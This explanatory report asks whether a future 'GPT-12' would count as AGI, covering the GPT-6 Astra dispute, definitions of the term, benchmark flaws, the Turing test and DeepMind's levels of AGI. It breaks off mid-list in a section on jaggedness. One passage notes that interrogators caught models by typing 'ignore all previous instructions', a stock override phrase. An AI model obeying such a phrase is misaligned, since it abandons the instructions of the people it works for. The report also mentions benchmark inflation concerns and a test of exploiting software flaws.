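# Would a Future "GPT-12" Count as Artificial General Intelligence?

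## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. People who use the term disagree about how wide the range has to be, which humans set the level, whether the system must keep learning after its release, and whether it needs a body. These disagreements also apply to whether a future "GPT-12" would count as AGI. In September 2026, the same question came up about a model that people could already use.

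### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

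That is Brockman's own opinion, and he took some care not to present it as OpenAI's. When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had under an agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, correctly reported that the company had made no official claim, but that its president had made a personal one. Other reporters blurred this distinction. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, left out Brockman's hedge, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the view that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI to the company itself.

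Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next one. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a claim that covers three models and depends on other people's thresholds. Brockman also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, and that events had not gone that way at all.

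"AGI has arrived," Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6, crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more of the processors that such models run on. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasted this with a call for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns that OpenAI's chief scientist made the same day. Huang had already made a similar announcement in March, which Kahn (2026) covered in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* He pointed to the popularity of AI agents that time, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. As the TechSpot title implies, Huang has a commercial motive. That doesn't settle whether he was right, but making the claim twice in six months on different grounds suggests that he had no fixed standard for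 AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but denied that success on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks, proves AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports the exchange and criticizes both men. Forrester's analysts thought Huang's undefined claim sounded like marketing. They complained that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but then moved the argument to ten harder tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything.

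So people who broadly agreed that Astra was very good reached opposite verdicts on it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian researchers rejected the claim that Astra was AGI, but for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction that an experiment could disprove. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge the claim by, a problem that no experiment on Astra would solve. Johnson responded to the phrase "smarter than humans" by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory, and anyone who wants a verdict on GPT-12 has to answer the same questions first.

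### No agreed test

The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, tried to clarify the argument a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

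The tests vary widely. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. The Lovelace Test requires it to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Nilsson's employment test requires it to hold human jobs, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires it to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The society adds newer proposals: puzzle environments with no instructions, measures of how long a task an AI can finish alone, a Google DeepMind grid that separates breadth of ability from level of performance, and the ten tasks that Marcus favours.

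It concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its comparison is also incomplete, because it had to use evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence. The deeper problem seems to be that the tests aren't more and less precise measures of the same quantity.

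 A machine could converse flawlessly for a year and never find the coffee.

The society also warns against judging one system by another's abilities. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution was still open to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced it, and Astra formalised and verified the result. Credit therefore belongs partly to a system that the AGI claims were not about.

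### Where the term came from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of automated military production and operations. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They also had to be able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and to be of use in almost every phase of operations that would otherwise depend on a human mind. The standard is human throughout, and the last part concerns usefulness in the field more than what happens inside the machine.

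In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, came up with the same phrase for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. (Legg is a co-author of the DeepMind paper, so this is partly his own account.) *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007, defined the term as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

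That wording does not mention human beings. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Goertzel still regards the human level as "an arbitrary point", and the early researchers fully expected machines to pass it. For them the important word was "general", in contrast to programs that did one thing. Musser describes how the idea of generality has since fused with the idea of superhuman intelligence, although a machine can have one without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Two differing views of today's models can each claim some basis in the original idea. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who keeps generality and superhuman intelligence separate, argues that the first large language models were already general, if barely articulate, and that AGI therefore arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, thinks a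 truly intelligent system would learn far more than today's models do, from far less reading.

### What a "GPT" is

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. Over an enormous quantity of text, the network learns grammar and a good deal about the world, because many sentences are hard to finish without that knowledge. This is why Agüera y Arcas considers next-word prediction a special task, unlike chess. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions, reason through problems in steps and take actions on a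 computer.

After training a model, developers normally freeze its weights. Millions of people can then use the same copy without their conversations changing it. If a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, software has usually saved some text and added it to the model's input again.

That software belongs to the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, stored notes and repeated turns. A harness might pass the model's output to a web browser, return whatever the browser shows, let the model choose its next step, and repeat this for hours. The system is the model plus its harness, tools and memory. Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, by the AGI Society's account, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Adding more to a harness doesn't always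 help, though. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the written "skills" OpenAI had painstakingly built to guide its models now made Astra perform worse.

A definition of AGI could apply to the model alone or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how the components fit together, the components may not separate cleanly, and the bare model's score is a poor guide to how the product will behave in use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. Brockman goes further and considers it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes, so long as the system adapts to what its user needs. Anyone who thinks real learning has to change the learner will reject that view.

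The number in the name settles none of this. "GPT-12" is a placeholder for a language model several generations beyond those of late 2026, and OpenAI has announced no such product. A higher number means that OpenAI regards the model as a successor, and usually as a better one, but the company chooses the number. It has used 3.5 and 5.6 as well as whole numbers, and it could reach 12 quickly or never. Numbers are also a poor guide to dates. Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, yet ChatGPT launched that November on GPT-3.5, and the public got GPT-4 the following March. Some models have no public number at all, including the one behind the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI says was stronger than GPT-6 Astra.

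### Three versions of GPT-12

The name "GPT-12" implies little about the system's abilities, so this report stipulates three versions for comparison. They are not predictions about what OpenAI or anyone else will build. The sections that follow apply every definition of AGI to the same three versions.

The fixed model gets top scores on every exam-style test. Its weights do not change, and it has no memory between conversations. Suppose a firm uses it for bookkeeping, and on Monday an employee explains that one supplier always bills in euros. The model handles Monday's invoices correctly. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, the employee has to explain the supplier's billing again.

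The project agent is the fixed model plus tools and stored notes, and it can run digital projects for weeks. It writes down the rule about the euros, reads the note on Tuesday, and works through the whole quarter's accounts with little help. Its weights haven't changed, so everything it has learned about the firm is in its files, and if a note is missing or badly phrased, the lesson is lost.

The learning agent adds the ability to operate robots and continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained while in use. After a year it is better at the firm's work than when it started, even on problems that no note describes, and it can use a robot to count the stock in the warehouse. If a definition of AGI includes the learning agent but excludes the project agent, it matters whether the reason is the learning, the robots or both.

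The historical definitions give different results for these three systems. The fixed model reasons with general knowledge, as Gubrud required, but it can hardly be used in any phase of an operation that lasts longer than a conversation. The project agent can do the desk work. That is enough unless Gubrud's "operations" include physical work, in which case only the learning agent qualifies.

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition doesn't mention robots, so the main difficulty is learning. The fixed model can solve an unfamiliar problem within a conversation but then loses the solution, so on a strict reading it hasn't learned. The project agent keeps the solution in a file, and people who share Brockman's view of memory would probably say it meets the condition. The learning agent meets it on any reading, though people could still argue about whether each of the three has "a reasonable degree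 of self-understanding". Musser reports that Goertzel thinks Astra does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark, which the 2007 definition doesn't mention.

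## What a top benchmark score would show

The simplest case for calling GPT-12 AGI would rest on its test scores:

1. GPT-12 gets a near-perfect score on every benchmark.
2. A near-perfect score on a benchmark shows that a system has the ability the benchmark is named for.
3. Between them, the benchmarks cover what intelligence does.
4. So GPT-12 has human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, which makes it AGI.

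People who argue that top benchmark scores would make GPT-12 an AGI usually assume, without saying so, that a high score shows the ability being tested, because this seems obvious with human examinees. It is less obvious with machines. The claim that the benchmarks cover everything general intelligence requires is weaker still. The claim that GPT-12 has top scores would hold only as of a particular date, since researchers keep writing new benchmarks.

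### How a benchmark is built and scored

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric that researchers take to represent a task or set of abilities, and that a community adopts to compare methods. Comparison was the original purpose. Benchmarks descend from shared tasks of the 1980s, which showed engineers whose method worked better in practice.

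Humanity's Last Exam is a good example of how people now build benchmarks. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover subjects from hummingbird anatomy to Biblical Hebrew, though 41% are on mathematics. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) explains that the organisers tried every question on leading models and threw out any that a model could answer. The first scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for OpenAI's o1, were therefore low by design and mainly show that the filter worked.

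A benchmark score depends on the exact version of the model, how long it may reason, its harness and the grader. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch page and found that five figures had changed within hours. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI's listed mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and was 83% the next day. The corrected version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 87.8% again.

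OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions to get a better number. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic's models, so deliberate inflation doesn't explain all of them. But a swing of nearly ten points is larger than the noise OpenAI described.

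### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall a solution while appearing to work it out. OpenAI was concerned about contamination in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version OpenAI later built from flaws found between June and August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on the number of steps. Contamination may not fully explain these drops, because the new version has only 20 flaws and some of them may be impossible to exploit in the required way.

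A benchmark's owner can also check for contamination by holding some problems back. This matters for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because OpenAI paid for it and has access to much of it. In the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those held back. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and cheating would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

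A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all six models in OpenAI's corrected table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark that is far from saturated, Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude scores 55.8%, a large gap that the GPQA scores do not show.

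The hardest problem to fix is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Riemer and Peter use the bar exam as an example. A student who does well on it will probably make a competent lawyer, because the knowledge needed to pass carries over to the job. A passing score shows that a language model can produce correct-looking legal answers, but not whether it could counsel a nervous client.

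Even tests written for machines can have misleading names. OpenAI's internal benchmark gives Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it 51%. Both figures can be right, because tests can define "hallucination rate" differently. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed. OpenAI's method is harder to establish because its technical documentation omits even the number of test items, as Reuel and Hardy found.

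A correct answer can also come from a different ability than the one the test was meant to measure. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, according to an Epoch post quoted by longform.social. FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, so the answer counted, but it showed skill at searching the literature more than at research mathematics. Longform.social also calls all AI models sophisticated search engines, but one problem is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

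### The Turing test

The Turing test was the best-known proposed sign of machine intelligence for 75 years. In Turing's version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, who both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which witness is human.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled version of the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers recruited through Prolific. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to a human and a machine on a split screen, then had to choose which was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot an obvious machine. They also instructed some of the modern models to adopt the persona of an introverted young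 person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human. A machine that they couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
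| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona more than passed, since interrogators chose it over the real person almost three times out of four. The persona doubled its score but didn't make it any better at reasoning. GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, did no better than a chatbot almost sixty years older. A test with these results probably doesn't mainly measure intelligence.

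In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style when explaining their verdicts. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something, so a capable model has to feign ignorance to pass. Jones and Bergen say the test measures "substitutability", or whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

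A defender of Turing could reply that this was an easy version of the test. The typical game lasted eight messages, and the most successful interrogators were the few who said something bizarre or typed "ignore all previous instructions". Experts with several hours might still identify GPT-4.5 as a machine. That is probably true, but a defender who argues this concedes that the original description of the test was too loose to be conclusive. Even Brockman, who named three candidates for the first AGI, did not include GPT-4.5.

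### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder to pass by sounding right, because its problems are research-level and have definite answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, in October 2025. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro held the record at 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two of the problems that winter, one in the grading and one in the wording, and corrected the affected scores.

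Epoch released a second version on June 12, 2026. It has 43 Tier 4 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, and the main score uses the 41 private ones. On this version, OpenAI's corrected table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems. Astra soon solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported on September 12. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably explains little of the rise from 13% to 98% in eleven months.

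In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had earlier guessed that the models of the time would together solve less than 70% of the benchmark, however often they were run. That may well have been right about GPT-5 and its contemporaries, but the guess did not cover later models.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. The leading score was 38.3% in January 2026. In OpenAI's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 has 65.0% and Astra 57.2%, both with tools, so some of the rise since January may come from the tools. Astra had nearly finished Tier 4 but was well behind a competitor on this test, which is also heavy on mathematics.

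By the time a benchmark saturates, researchers often have a harder one ready. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test spanning fields from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%.

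"Every benchmark" means every benchmark that exists on a given day. GPT-12 could get top scores on all of them at launch and fail a new one a month later without having changed. Test writers look for tasks that current models can't do, and as long as they find some, new benchmarks will start with low scores. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence against AGI, unless ordinary people do well on the same tasks.

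### Joining many tests into one number

Since no single benchmark lasts, Epoch combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It treats the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

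Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, one four units above it 98.2%, and one five units above it 99.3%. The same one-unit gain in ability therefore adds 23 points in the middle of the curve but only about one point near the top. This flat upper end is called saturation. Because of it, Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 sets a minimum for its mathematical ability but gives little information about how far the ability exceeds that minimum.

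The researchers estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models share benchmarks with each. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The record on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

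Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, which scores people relative to one another, but the ECI compares only models. Its difficulty ratings for benchmarks also come from models' results, so a task that any child finds easy counts as hard if models fail it. The scale has no maximum and no human reference point. A score of 250 for GPT-12 would be astonishing progress, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-12 had reached human level.

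The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they kept the assumption for simplicity, and it works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the fitted curves explain about 81% of the variation. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is some support for talking about general ability.

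GPT-6 Astra shows how a single overall score can hide differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, gives it an overall score of 166, the highest at the time, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the 170 means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software, so a software company that chose Astra for its higher overall score would have bought the weaker model for programming. Astra's overall lead over Fable is also only two points, while Epoch's 90% uncertainty intervals for earlier record-holders, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about three to five points wide.

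A different choice of tests reverses the order. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, as listed in OpenAI's own table, Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and Astra 61.2, barely above the 60.9 of the model Astra replaced. Both indexes are carefully made, but they rank the models differently because they include different benchmarks, and choosing benchmarks means deciding what intelligence consists of.

### The best reply for benchmarks

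Other people can check a benchmark result, unlike most claims about AGI. Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter who submits it. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, publishes its problems, the AI systems' solutions, the referees' reports and the costs. If OpenAI had claimed only that Astra felt like AGI, Forlini would have had nothing to compare with the archived copies.

The doubters also have a poor record. They have repeatedly named tests that machines couldn't pass, and machines have later passed them. In January 2026, Riemer and Peter wrote that AI was failing Humanity's Last Exam, with the best model at 38%. Eight months later, the best model scored 65%. A critic who responds to each success by naming a harder test starts to seem impossible to persuade with any result.

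Training for the test can't fully explain the rising scores, because models also improve on problems that nobody could have trained them for. Riemer and Peter argue that developers treat benchmarks as targets, so that each gain "just means getting better at the specific test". Developers do have an incentive to do this, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that they may run benchmarks regularly while they are building a model.

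The models have become more able, even though developers also train them for tests. On the recent software flaws, Astra did several times better than Sol. First Proof uses new problems in each round, and thirty experts graded its October round. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra alone solved seven of ten problems, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round, and that an academic harness built on Astra solved nine. Astra also helped prove a result that had no answer key, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best earlier bound was 240.

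The reply therefore makes it reasonable to expect that GPT-12 would do very well on any exam people name today, and that its scores would reflect real ability, but it doesn't show that those exams cover what intelligence does. A checkable benchmark needs tasks that someone can specify in advance and grade by a fixed rule, and much of what people do isn't like that. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes its benchmark as a test of "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and says that a high score would not alone suggest AGI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November 2026 the two models at the top of the ECI still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

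### The verdict on the three versions

If AGI means top scores on exam-style benchmarks, all three versions of GPT-12 are AGI. The fixed model gets those scores by assumption, and the project agent and the learning agent have all of its abilities. The fixed model could also pass a five-minute Turing test, because the test is a single conversation and the model only lacks memory between conversations.

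Some newer benchmarks require a system to operate a computer, which the fixed model couldn't do without tools. Including these benchmarks would separate it from the other two versions, but the test would then partly measure the ability to do work, which can be measured more directly. On exams alone, all three versions get the same marks, so the bookkeeping firm couldn't learn from the scores whether it would have to explain the supplier's euros again.

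## How many tasks, and how well

Exam scores don't show how far a system's ability extends beyond exams. That depends on both its generality, or how many kinds of task it can do, and its level, or how well it does each kind. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can do little else. A 2023 chatbot would attempt a sonnet, a tax question or a piece of code, but often did it badly. Few people would call either AGI. People disagree about how general AGI must be, how well it must perform, which tasks count, and whose performance sets the standard.

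### DeepMind's levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, arranges generality and performance in a grid. The two columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or judging when to ask for help. The rows are six levels of performance. The examples are the paper's own, mostly from 2023 or earlier.

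| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
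| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

The first version of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later writers still use that name. The calculator is at Level 0 because ordinary software counts as "No AI" in the grid. Its nearest AI equivalent is a program like Stockfish, which beats every human at chess but can't do anything else.

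Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Emerging overall. They judged that the chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

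A system qualifies if it is able to do the tasks, even if it has no body and has never been deployed. It also doesn't have to work unsupervised, because autonomy has a separate scale. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions.

The grid defines performance levels much more clearly than generality. The paper doesn't propose a benchmark, and it leaves open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory. Its statements about the share are inconsistent. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper also expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. It adds that anyone can show a system isn't AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes 60% of the tasks would satisfy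 "most" but not "a very high percentage", and a critic could use a few good counterexamples to reject a system that passes 95%.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework classes every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, found that the framework needs to explain in more detail how percentiles correspond to levels. It also found no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves both largely to the laboratory that wrote the framework and also builds the models.

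### Where later assessments place the models

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the systems of about 2024 were still Emerging on this scale. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reached the same conclusion in April 2026 in *Do we already have AGI?*, where he wrote that even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper keeps that rating.

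*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, still treats human-level AGI as a future milestone, perhaps less than ten years away. Yet it mentions that AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which no unskilled human could have done.

The rating has stayed the same partly because the Emerging row covers such a wide range of ability. A model that beats most professionals on 45% of cognitive tasks gets the same overall label as one that barely beats a novice on all of them, so a model rated Emerging in 2026 may be much better than one rated Emerging in 2023. Without an agreed list of tasks, nobody can tell how close a model is to the next row.

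### The argument that AGI is already here

Some researchers think generality matters much more than the level of performance. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that generality is the key property and that the language models of the time already had it. They described five kinds of generality in these models, including the ability to discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many different tasks, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages.

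The fifth kind, which they call instructability, is the most important to their argument. A narrow program does only the tasks its engineers prepared it for, but a language model can attempt any task someone can describe to it. Their example is asking for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, which probably nobody had trained a model to produce.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compare the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. In their view, fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

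The comparison with ENIAC only partly works. ENIAC was general because people could program it with loops and conditions, and a slow computer can still get the right answer. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong has failed at the task, and waiting longer doesn't help. Morris and colleagues similarly object that a model that writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) more bluntly placed the claim among breathless predictions going back to the 1960s.

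By 2026 the models were much more reliable, and the argument had become stronger. The *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It then sets aside requirements that no human meets, such as perfection or mastery of every subject.

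Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California San Diego. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought the best language models had met the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The lead author said that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

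This is a good reply to anyone who demands more of a machine than of a person. But several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were unconvinced. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument. It begins as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. But when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and answer that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent. Story agreed that the alien might be intelligent, but pointed out that it wouldn't fit a definition based on what humans can do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects to a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

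The three tiers also rest on the assumption that anyone who can do the harder things can do the easier ones. That is mostly true of people (an olympiad gold medallist can almost certainly arrange for someone to paint a bathroom), but it isn't a safe assumption about machines.

### Jaggedness

A system has jagged ability when it performs far better than people on some tasks but worse on others that look easier. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, citing an earlier paper. The best-known evidence is a 2023 field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

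Todd's case against existing AGI depends on jaggedness. In April 2026, he considered AI superhuman at reading text and recalling information, and expert-level at coding tasks of several hours and at science questions with known answers. But he also thought it worse than almost all humans at four kinds of task:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
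- visual tasks, including simple web navigation and flying a drone
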